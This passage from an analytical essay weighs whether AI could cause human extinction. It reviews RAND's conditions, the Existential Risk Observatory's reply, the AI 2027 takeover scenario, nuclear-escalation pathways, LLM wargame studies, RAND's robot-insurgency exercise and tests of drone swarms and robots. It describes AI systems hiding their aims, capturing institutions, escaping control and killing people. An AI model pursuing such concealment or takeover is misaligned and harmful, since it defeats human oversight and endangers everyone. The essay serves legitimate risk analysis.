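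The harms that Vermeer and colleagues list are all far less severe than extinction. They think a lone criminal with hijacked robots might cause one mass-casualty event, an organised group might cause several, and a hostile state might cause something like a general war. The remedies they discuss include keeping general AI out of robot controllers, allowing software updates only over a cable at an authorised charging station, and preferring specialised machines, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid. These measures would make robots harder to hijack, but they would help less if the owners willingly put an AI in charge.

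### Taking control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that RAND examined the wrong event. People who seize power usually show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless, and seldom begin by killing everyone they want to rule. The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered to Germany in May 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the country's population. An AI that had gained control of the world in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

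The ratio is too low because it omits the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting. Including them roughly triples it, to about one in 2,600, but doesn't change the argument. The occupation that followed also gives the Observatory some support. The Germans used population registers that Dutch officials kept up to date, and trains that the Dutch railways ran, to deport and murder about three quarters of the country's Jews, more than 100,000 people. Control of the country made it possible for a fairly small number of killers to do this over several years.

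But the Dutch surrendered because most of them expected to survive. An AI that had announced that it intended to kill everyone could offer nothing in return for surrender, so it would have to hide that aim or acquire it later. The Germans also had an army to occupy the country, while an AI would need human collaborators or robots. And the Germans were conquering only one country, while Britain watched and fought on. An AI would have to subdue every state able to resist, or persuade them all that they had no reason to.

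More than 20,000 Dutch Jews went into hiding, and most of them were still alive when Allied armies arrived. Even a thorough occupier with good records missed people, but people hiding after a takeover of the whole world would have no outside army to wait for.

Applied to RAND's four conditions, the Observatory's argument relaxes some of them and postpones another:

| RAND's condition | In a sudden attack | After an AI has taken control |
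|---|---|---|
| Aim of extinction | Needed from the start | Still needed, but it could arise later |
| Control of physical systems | The AI must get hold of them while people can still stop it | It already has them |
| Human help and concealment | Needed until the attack has succeeded | Needed during the takeover; afterwards, force could replace some of the deception |
| Survival without people | Needed within days | Needed only when the last workers die |

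The biggest change is the time available. The isolated communities RAND describes are a serious obstacle to an attacker who must finish before defenders recover, but much less of one to a ruler with a century to look for them. The arrangement in the last row only postpones the need for robots. An AI could keep a few million people alive indefinitely as mechanics and miners, but humanity would not be extinct while it did. To kill those people and continue to function, the AI would need robots.

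One reader of the reply wanted a concrete strategy and pointed out that even a rogue AI has limited tools. The Observatory answered that whoever rules a population can order one part of it to kill another, as has happened in genocides, and that an AI would be in no hurry. This is a reasonable answer about the killing, but it barely explains how the AI would get control. The Observatory suggested that AI could manipulate the news and social media until people did not want to resist, or steal money and hire whomever it needed, but conceded that all of this is speculative.

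The Observatory's reply is also slightly unfair to RAND on one point. The Observatory objects that RAND required robots for the pathogen case when an AI could simply hire people, but RAND's report names human assistance as an alternative to robots.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known detailed story of an AI takeover, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), deals with control first and killing second, much as the Observatory recommends. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. During 2027, those systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. Everyone dies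 in one of the story's two endings, called "race", while things turn out much better for people in the other, called "slowdown".

By the last chapter of the race ending in *AI 2027*, a system called Consensus-1 controls the world. Few people would resist it even if they saw a reason to, because it has captured the political institutions and people trust it more with each week that passes without treachery. For about three months in 2030, it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that the remaining humans are in the way. Engineered diseases kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors, such as sailors in submarines and people in private bunkers. Robots scan the brains of the dead so that the AI can study or revive them later.

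In *AI 2027*, killing people is the smallest part of what robots do. Before the attack, an automated industry is spreading across land that people had left empty. This industry lets Consensus-1 do without human workers, so it has met RAND's fourth condition before anyone dies. Diseases then do nearly all of the killing, and drones hunt the survivors. The drones have comparatively few targets, which avoids most of the problems of numbers and delivery that make a drone-only attack on humanity so impractical. They must still find everyone who escaped infection, which is RAND's key limitation, and *AI 2027* covers this in half a sentence. With factories on every continent, Consensus-1 could presumably wait for the submarines to run out of food, but *AI 2027* does not explain how it finds herders, islanders or people who have hidden well.

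Several earlier steps are also assumptions. AI research has to accelerate enormously once AI does it. The resulting systems have to end up with aims that their makers did not intend, and conceal them. Governments have to hand over power and land, and robots have to become good enough to build and maintain an industrial economy with little human help. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends, and calls predicting superhuman AI impossible. The factories and the killing come more than three years after the end of 2026.

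Consensus-1 kills people because they obstruct its expansion, a motive that deserves more attention than the story gives it. By then people have no power to stop it, and it might give up very little by leaving them a small part of the Earth. According to *AI 2027*'s own summary, the American AI in the slowdown ending promises a hostile Chinese AI resources in distant space in return for cooperation. An AI can evidently lose less by granting something to an obstacle than by fighting it. But the Chinese AI can cause trouble if it gets nothing, while powerless humans cannot. Their survival would depend on whether the AI cares about them even slightly, which nobody knows how to predict.

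Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that killing humanity with a biological weapon would be "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". His main objection is that only one side in the story benefits from superhuman AI. A world able to build Consensus-1 would presumably also use AI to detect new diseases, make treatments and protect its computers, so an attack that would succeed against the hospitals and laboratories of 2025 might fail by 2030.

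The story contains a partial reply to Buterin's objection. If the institutions that should protect people rely on Consensus-1 or on systems that cooperate with it, better technology does not help them, because the attacker controls the defence. The objection is strong if there are many AI systems and some reliably serve their users, but much weaker if every capable system has similar hidden aims or if people have put one of those systems in charge of everything. The disagreement is therefore more about whether humanity would still have trustworthy AI when the attack came than about disease.

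### If nobody can predict the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more generally in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would have aims nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Their conclusion does not depend on any particular weapon. A novice playing the best chess program cannot predict which moves will beat him, but he can be confident that he will lose. On this view, finding a flaw in one route to extinction does not show that humanity would survive, because the AI would take another route.

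The Observatory makes a similar argument against RAND. It says the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and that trying to predict the plans of something far cleverer than oneself is unpromising. This is a fair criticism of any claim that RAND covered every possibility. Vermeer himself mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, which was not among his three cases.

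In chess, both players start with the same pieces. A strong player who starts without the queen and both rooks can lose to a mediocre one, and an AI that depends on human technicians, power stations and chip factories starts with a comparable handicap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) devotes a chapter to why intelligence alone is not enough, distinguishing it from resources and from coordination. A more intelligent system would use its resources better and would probably find ways to get more, but getting them would take time, during which people may notice.

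To meet RAND's fourth condition, an AI would need a replacement for human labour, but that replacement might not have to be robots. General-purpose robots are the replacement that engineers know how to work towards. A system that could invent microscopic machines or useful new organisms might build and repair what it needed without anything that looked like a robot. If so, slow progress in robotics would offer less protection than it seems to, though nobody has shown that such inventions are possible on the necessary scale.

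Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda aimed partly at American national security officials. It describes two outcomes that correspond closely to the two routes to extinction. A war between great powers over AI causes "catastrophic harm", while loss of control leads to AI disempowering humanity, "which likely results in human extinction". The first judgement fits RAND's finding about nuclear war. The second needs a separate argument that disempowerment leads to extinction, because people could lose power and go on living.

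Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent loss of power and extinction as separate outcomes. Benjamin Boudreaux, who appeared on the panel with Geist, told The Debrief's audience that an existential catastrophe could consist of people ceasing to do anything meaningful, with nobody killed. Such a future might be dreadful, but it would not be extinction. Evidence that AI could take control is therefore only partial evidence that it would kill everyone. Someone who argues that control leads to extinction must also argue that the AI would either want people dead or use up the land, water and air they need without caring about them.

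### From conditions to probabilities

Analysts can use a scenario to work out what an outcome would require. RAND's researchers started from human extinction and worked backward, concluding that it would require an AI that could run without human maintainers. That conclusion would hold even if all three of their cases proved unrealistic, because almost any attack would leave survivors, and a system that still worked would have to hunt them down. It is harder to be sure that a list of requirements is complete. The Observatory's version changes the point at which each condition must hold, and another route to extinction might have different requirements altogether.

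None of these works has the information needed to get from conditions to a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to extinction into steps, such as a dangerous system, its spread, failed intervention and failed recovery. They argue that each step needs separate evidence, but do not estimate a probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has given his own estimate, describing such figures as "just making a wild guess".

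Adding detail to a scenario makes it more persuasive but less likely. *AI 2027* drew on 25 exercises and a hundred reviewers, which could help show whether one event follows sensibly from another, but not how often real events would take that course. Its exact ending, with Consensus-1 and its diseases in 2030, is therefore very improbable, even if *AI 2027* is right about the general danger. Refuting that ending would rule out only one of many possible routes to extinction. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each would add up to nearly 10 per cent, and nobody knows how many routes there are or how likely each one is.

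The four conditions are still useful because observers can check some of them. An AI's aims are hard to inspect, and successful deception is by definition hard to detect. But machines would replace human labour largely in the open, in power stations, mines and repair shops, where anyone could see whether the people had left and the machinery was still running.

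## Exercises and simulations: escalating wars and a robot uprising

Robot weapons could help cause a catastrophe by making war between nuclear powers more likely, in which case nuclear weapons would do most of the killing. This would require neither billions of drones nor an AI whose goal is to kill people, and Maas and colleagues thought it had far more potential to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms. Such a war would probably not cause extinction, since RAND's researchers found that some people would survive even if the world's whole nuclear arsenal were used.

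### From a skirmish to a nuclear war

Escalation starts with a government's decision to fight, and a government that sends robots instead of soldiers risks mostly equipment rather than lives. Aguirre points out that the United States has already shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain other countries. Autonomous weapons could make such strikes even easier and allow more countries to carry them out. Every strike gives someone a reason to retaliate, and some of the countries involved will have nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies.

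When both sides have robots, designers have reason to make their weapons faster and less predictable. Commanders want to know in advance what a weapon will do, but an enemy machine can exploit a predictable opponent. A weapon that waits for permission may also lose to one that doesn't. Aguirre expects the machines to end up reacting to each other in ways nobody foresaw, and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Sharkey's imagined tank war escalates in this way.

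A clash of this kind becomes much more dangerous if it threatens nuclear forces. Nuclear powers deter one another because some of their weapons, often those on submarines, would survive a surprise attack. Maas and colleagues worry that cheap naval drones could track the submarines. Even if the drones worked poorly, a state that believed they had found all its enemy's submarines might be tempted to strike first, and an enemy that believed its submarines had been found might launch early for fear of losing them. Even a drone sent only to watch could be mistaken for a scout for an attack.

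Maas and colleagues describe six pathways from military AI to nuclear war. The table's last column separates robots from other uses of AI.

| Pathway | How it could lead to nuclear war | Part played by robots |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear decisions | A system authorises a launch or chooses targets, and acts on a false alarm | None |
| Leaders have less time | Faster fighting, or fear of an enemy's faster machines, pushes people into rushed decisions | Large, if robots do the fighting |
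| AI runs supporting systems | A fault in a power grid, an intelligence computer or a vehicle carrying warheads spreads to the nuclear forces | Small |
| False information | Fabricated or distorted reports mislead leaders during a crisis | None |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Hackers disrupt warning or command systems, or a state mistakes an attack on its ordinary forces for one on its nuclear forces | None |
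| A change in the military balance | Drones find submarines or loiter near missiles, so that a first strike looks possible | Large |

Robots play a large part in only two of the six. Much of the evidence that AI makes nuclear war more likely is therefore not about killer robots, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about hacking or false information.

The first pathway has a partial precedent. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which officers could switch on during a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with only a few people involved. Maas and colleagues found little sign that governments want to go further. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will keep control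 of nuclear decisions, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*.

Any of these pathways could lead a state to choose war because it thinks it can win. Maas and colleagues also list three ways a war could start by mistake. Leaders might act on wrong information, a launch might happen without a proper decision, or a third party might provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other, which they call catalytic escalation. Catalytic escalation would let a small group, or an AI system, cause far more deaths than its own weapons could.

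### Aguirre's expected-loss argument

Aguirre tried to put numbers on this route. He cited estimates that the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades is somewhere between 0.5 and 20 per cent, and wrote that a large one would probably kill between 1 and 7 billion people in its first year. He then supposed that autonomous weapons would raise the chance of such a war by a tenth:

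*Expected extra deaths = chance of nuclear war × proportional increase × deaths in the war*

The lowest figures give 0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion, or 500,000 deaths. The highest give 0.20 × 0.1 × 7 billion, or 140 million, though Aguirre writes 150 million. The 10 per cent increase is relative, so a 20 per cent chance of war becomes 22 per cent, and a 0.5 per cent chance becomes 0.55 per cent. The death tolls are averages over possible outcomes. Most likely there would be no nuclear war and so no extra deaths, but there would be a small added chance of billions.

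Aguirre weighed this loss against the best argument for robot weapons, which is that they could fight in place of soldiers. If a war would kill 50,000 soldiers, replacing them all with robots would save 50,000 lives. But if a nuclear war would kill a billion people, using the robots would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000. He thought no war that stayed conventional would be large enough to reverse this result.

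The 10 per cent increase is an assumption. Nobody has measured how autonomous weapons affect the chance of nuclear war, and it is hard to see how anybody could. If robots instead made nuclear war 10 per cent less likely, the same formula would give an equal number of lives saved.

The reader who disputed Aguirre's estimate for an attack on a city also disputed this one. He put deaths in wars involving states at 87,000 a year. If automation prevented a quarter of them, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades, more than the 500,000 at the bottom of Aguirre's range. He thought the true values were probably nearer the bottom of the range than the top. He accepted that a 10 per cent increase in the chance of nuclear war would still outweigh the lives saved, but he considered 10 per cent too pessimistic.

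The result depends almost entirely on the starting figures. With Aguirre's lowest estimates, robots would have to raise the chance of nuclear war by 13 per cent to cancel out the 650,000 lives saved, but with his highest, about one part in 2,000 would be enough. The disagreement about robots therefore depends partly on an older one about how likely nuclear war already is.

The reader also doubted that robots would make serious wars more likely. He argued that governments mostly go to war over national interests, and that an incident is easier to contain if nobody has died. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate when the aircraft had no crew. But the United States might not have sent a crewed aircraft so close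 to Iran. Robots can make incidents more frequent but less serious, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Robot weapons could also deter a war. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, cites survey experiments in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). They suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because leaders have less chance to back down. The drawback is that leaders also have less chance to back down after a false alarm.

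Aguirre's argument gives a strong reason to care about even tiny changes in the risk of nuclear war, but no independent reason to think that robots would increase that risk. It is also about a global catastrophe, not human extinction, since even his highest death toll would have left several hundred million people alive in 2020.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can't stage real nuclear crises, so they have asked large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play national leaders in simulated ones. The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024). It tested five models, now several generations old, and found that all of them escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*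 (2025), the models in that study chose from 27 options over a simulated 14-day crisis, and none calmed the conflict over the course of a game.

Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time led rival nuclear superpowers, and both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to imitate an accident or an unauthorised attack. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

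At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Payne's breakdown shows that Claude used them in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn.

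Eight of the options involved a concession, and no model chose any of them in roughly 650 moves. After one side took nuclear action of any kind, including threats and displays, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them, but the result is a good reason to distrust a model that has behaved cautiously in only one kind of test.

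Some press coverage made the models sound more reckless than they were. The unintended escalation in 86 per cent of games came from accidents that Payne's program had inserted, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reported that it occurred because models went beyond what their own reasoning called for. The article also reports Payne's caution that his study does not prove current systems dangerous.

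### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation when they set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. AI players ran both countries and chose their own aims. They avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

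One explanation for escalation is that models learn from writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats much more than backing down. League and Dawson suggest instead that the game's objectives may be responsible. They ran each version only a few times and concede that they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

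Payne's set-up looks likely to encourage escalation. In some scenarios, Payne told a model that its opportunity might not come again, or that it would lose if it was behind at the deadline. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and every game ended with a winner. A model that follows such instructions well will look aggressive, and it is hard to know how aggressive it would be without them. But real governments also have objectives and deadlines, so a model that is peaceful only when it is given no goal would not be a very safe adviser.

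Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models single multiple-choice questions instead of a continuing game. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers to these scenarios. They recommended threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

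Payne found nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, while Jensen and colleagues found it in under 2 per cent of single answers. Payne's games averaged almost 16 turns, with two decisions in each turn. If every decision had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of the games would have included it. This difference in what was counted therefore explains a good part of the gap. Differences in the models and the pressure of a long contest presumably explain the rest.

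The models in the second study were also inconsistent. The researchers put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when they advised North Korea, but 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in policy, since the scenarios have no correct answers. But a leader who asks once and gets a confident recommendation cannot know that a second attempt might have produced the opposite.

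Neither study included human players. The existing comparison with people comes from a 2024 exercise in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same crisis, a conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses could be more aggressive and changed with the scenario. The exercise used old models, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would compare with experts.

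Using human players would not settle the matter either. League and Dawson note that games push people towards action more than real life does, and that players' backgrounds and moods affect the outcome. A real president can also wait or telephone the other side, and knows that people would actually die. A game can show that a decision is possible, and repeated games can show which rule changes make it more common, but neither can show how often real leaders would make it. The 95 per cent figure describes only Payne's simulation and should not be used in any estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

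These experiments also have only a loose connection to robot weapons. The models played presidents and advisers, and none of the experiments tested whether giving one side autonomous weapons, such as tanks, made war more likely. They are mostly relevant to what might happen if leaders relied on AI advice when short of time. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when events move very fast. Robots could contribute by making events move that fast. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions, but a government could follow that rule and still have a leader approve a machine's recommendation after only two minutes of thought.

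### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

In 2025, RAND ran a different kind of exercise, in which human players faced robot opponents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months beginning that spring. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to agree on advice for the president.

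The four groups had 11 to 14 players each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials took part in the fourth run, which had no analysts, and the third run had only one official.

The players first heard about a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

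In the first half, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war requiring a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require even closer cooperation with China, to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. The players could agree on some steps whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

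Once they knew about the AI agents, all four groups wanted to attack them but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some wanted to encourage citizens to smash robots that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would destroy machines the country needed for its recovery.

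The players had no quick way to find out who was behind the attack and no list of the most vulnerable systems. They doubted that the government could shut down selected robots, because private companies, some of them foreign, make and run the machines. They wanted backups for essential services such as food, finance and health care. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, so the government might not be able to coordinate a response. Many players thought that once agents had spread as far as they had in the second half, an effective response might be nearly impossible.

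This is worrying evidence about preparedness, but not about how likely an uprising is. RAND's designers wrote the robot attack into the story and decided how far the agents had spread. They also asked the players to assume the world had otherwise changed little, because the events were only 12 to 18 months away. The exercise tested the government's response and stopped after two rounds of discussion, so it did not test whether the agents could have kept the factories running or defeated an army, let alone killed everyone.

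The first half may be more useful for judging the danger of a wider war. Experienced people discussed moving against China after only 26 deaths, without knowing who the attacker was. If they had guessed wrong, an AI system or a terrorist group could have set two nuclear powers against each other, the catalytic escalation that Maas and colleagues describe. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis, so the two governments could share what they knew.

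## Trials of robots and swarms: what the machines can do

RAND's exercise ended before it reached the question of whether machines could run a factory without workers. A terrorist attack would not require that. The drone would only have to reach a crowd, which cheap drones can already do, and would hardly need to recognise targets. An AI system that meant to outlast humanity would need robots that could mend a leaking pump, replace a transformer and build more robots. If drones did the killing, they would also have to operate in far larger numbers than in any swarm test so far.

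### Swarms

Many of the swarms in news reports are just large numbers of drones. Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer, pointed out in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA that the Russian drones attacking Ukraine in groups do not communicate with one another or coordinate their attacks.

*Will a UAS Swarm Overwhelm the Joint Force?* (Morrison, 2021), a thesis written at a US military college, describes one of the best-known tests of a real swarm. In 2016, three American F-18 fighters released 103 small drones called Perdix, which formed a group and manoeuvred together. In 2018, 1,108 drones flew at once in a Chinese entertainment show, but drones in light shows normally follow routes programmed in advance. A Chinese test in 2020 came closer to a weapon when a launcher released 48 loitering munitions, drones that circle until they have a target and then crash into it.

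Several recent tests have used far fewer drones. The table below compares two of the American tests in Morrison's thesis with three others. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reported a Swedish demonstration. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, ran a British Army trial. The company Auterion carried out a live-fire test, which the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức described in *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*.

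| Test | Drones | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 | Kept the drones spaced out behind a leader | One operator steered the whole group |
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 | Formed a group and manoeuvred together | Launched the drones from three fighters |
| Sweden, 2025 | 10 | Flew in formation and relayed video | Watched the video on the ground |
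| British Army, 2026 | 8 | Coordinated the drones during battlefield tasks | Gave orders to the group instead of to each drone |
| Auterion (maker's claim) | 3 | Navigated, kept formation, avoided collisions and steered the final approach | One operator chose three targets |

The later trials used fewer drones, but some set them harder tasks, so the smaller numbers do not mean that the technology has gone backwards. The Perdix drones only had to fly together, while Auterion says that each of its three drones destroyed a separate target. The British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with its eight drones and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027.

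Companies also claim that one person can now command many kinds of vehicle at once. Swarm Aero (2026), an American company, announced that a single operator had used its software to control seven kinds of aircraft and boats at a US Navy exercise, and that all three live shots hit their targets. Three shots are too few to establish a hit rate, because a system that missed half the time would still hit with all three in one test out of eight.

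In the weapons tests whose reports describe how an attack was authorised, a person still chose or approved the target. Rout's *Tashi, DroneVerse demonstrate edge-native drone swarms in live trials* describes a trial near Delhi in June 2026, on a mock battlefield the size of about three football pitches. Drones searched for a target and asked a human operator for permission to attack. Once they had it, they divided the remaining work among themselves without a central control station. In a second scenario, a search for survivors, one drone left with a low battery and the others divided up its area. If the companies' account is accurate, the need for permission was the main thing that kept the system from being an autonomous weapon. A designer could probably remove that step easily, but making the drones choose the right targets by themselves would be harder.

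A terrorist group would not need a swarm, but coordination would help in a much larger attack, because drones that cannot communicate may chase the same person while other people escape. The city attack that Aguirre describes would use nearly 2,000 times as many drones as the Perdix test. On his assumptions, an attack on all of humanity would use about 160 million times as many as the test.

CETC, a Chinese state-owned electronics company that works on swarms, said in September 2026 that "hundreds of drones flying together" can look impressive without being effective in combat (Liang 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). It wants people to judge a swarm by abilities such as surviving, understanding its surroundings and planning. A campaign lasting months would also need drones that could return, recharge and fly again. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency,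 tried to launch drones from a transport aircraft and catch them in the air, but Morrison says it had not recovered one by 2021.

### Defences against many drones at once

In September 2026, the American arms company Lockheed Martin demonstrated a drone swarm designed to stop another swarm. Its drones form a three-dimensional barrier and change formation as the attackers change course. *Noul război*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports the company's claim that the barrier kept working when some of its drones temporarily lost their connection. Such a defence must be able to keep formation, but we cannot infer from this ability what share of a determined attack it would stop.

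That share has to be extremely high when the attack is large. If a defence stops each drone independently with the same probability, the expected number that get through is:

*Drones that get through = drones launched × (1 − share stopped)*

A defence that stops 90 per cent of drones lets through one out of ten, or 100 out of 1,000. To let through only one out of 1,000, it would have to stop 99.9 per cent. Real defences may do worse against large attacks, because they can run out of ammunition or face more targets than they can track. This helps a terrorist more than an attacker who wants to kill everyone, who would still need ten times as many drones against a defence that stopped 90 per cent.

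### Robots on unfamiliar tasks

Most of the robots in recent tests use a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually train it to imitate recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. They hope it will also cope with objects and rooms that are not in the recordings.

Independent tests on real machines are rare. One of the better ones is *RoboChallenge* (2025), whose organisers let outside teams control their ten robots over the internet. Teams train their models on recordings that the organisers supply, then attempt 30 tabletop tasks. In June 2026, the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gave its model's success rate in the general-purpose category as 45 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a rival model.

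These robots had training data for the tasks they faced, so 45 per cent is probably too high for unfamiliar work. *X2Real* (2026) tested four models in a simulator, and the best model's success rate fell from 53.9 per cent under conditions similar to its training to 34.3 per cent under different ones. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reports a better result with real machines, which tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them. They completed 56 per cent of trials, according to the company (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, the success rate was 9 per cent, which suggests that more varied data can help a great deal. Nobody independent has confirmed the result, and these chores are easier to learn than work such as maintaining a power station.

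Longer jobs are much harder. In *PAIR* (2026), a test of household work that involved appliances, six versions of robot models made 120 attempts each, and none completed a single one. The tasks had about ten steps on average, and an early failure usually ruined the rest. A robot cannot put food in an oven if it has failed to pick up the food or open the door. If every step has the same chance of success and the robot cannot correct mistakes, then:

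*Chance of finishing = (success rate per step)<sup>number of steps</sup>*

A robot that completes each step correctly 90 per cent of the time would finish a ten-step job about 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it would finish that job about 90 per cent of the time, but it would still fail at a hundred-step repair nearly two-thirds of the time.

A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes does much better. If it could correct nine mistakes out of ten, a 99 per cent success rate per step would become 99.9 per cent, and it would finish the hundred-step repair about 90 per cent of the time. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a company, reports a coffee test in which a robot often failed at two steps in handling the filter. When it just tried again, it succeeded in 14 out of 100 trials at one step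 and 8 out of 100 at the other. With a small added program that took the history of the failed attempt into account, it succeeded in 94 and 82. The program dealt with known failures in one task, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on failures nobody had prepared for.

The same researchers report progress on the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in which simulated robots do household chores. By their own count, their system fully completed 45.4 per cent of its attempts at 100 chores. Robots in the contest can learn from 200 human demonstrations of each chore, so these tasks are not new to them either. An AI that had killed all the technicians would be unlikely to have 200 recordings of every repair it needed.

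In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winners of the 2025 contest examined some of their robot's failures. It dropped things, did steps in the wrong order, got stuck against furniture, behaved strangely in situations it had not seen in training, and sometimes began to fall backwards when it squatted. They did not think long tasks were impossible in principle, because the robot could often complete part of one. This fits the formula, which allows a robot to do most of the steps in a long job and still rarely finish it. Partial completion is some use when the job is clearing a table, but a generator produces no electricity until its repair is finished.

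### Robots in factories

Factory results look much better. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics and car company, says a humanoid robot in its car plant reached a 98 per cent success rate at some tasks, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). At the station where the robot supplies special nuts, its success rate had been 90.2 per cent four months earlier, in March 2026, and people achieve about 99 per cent.

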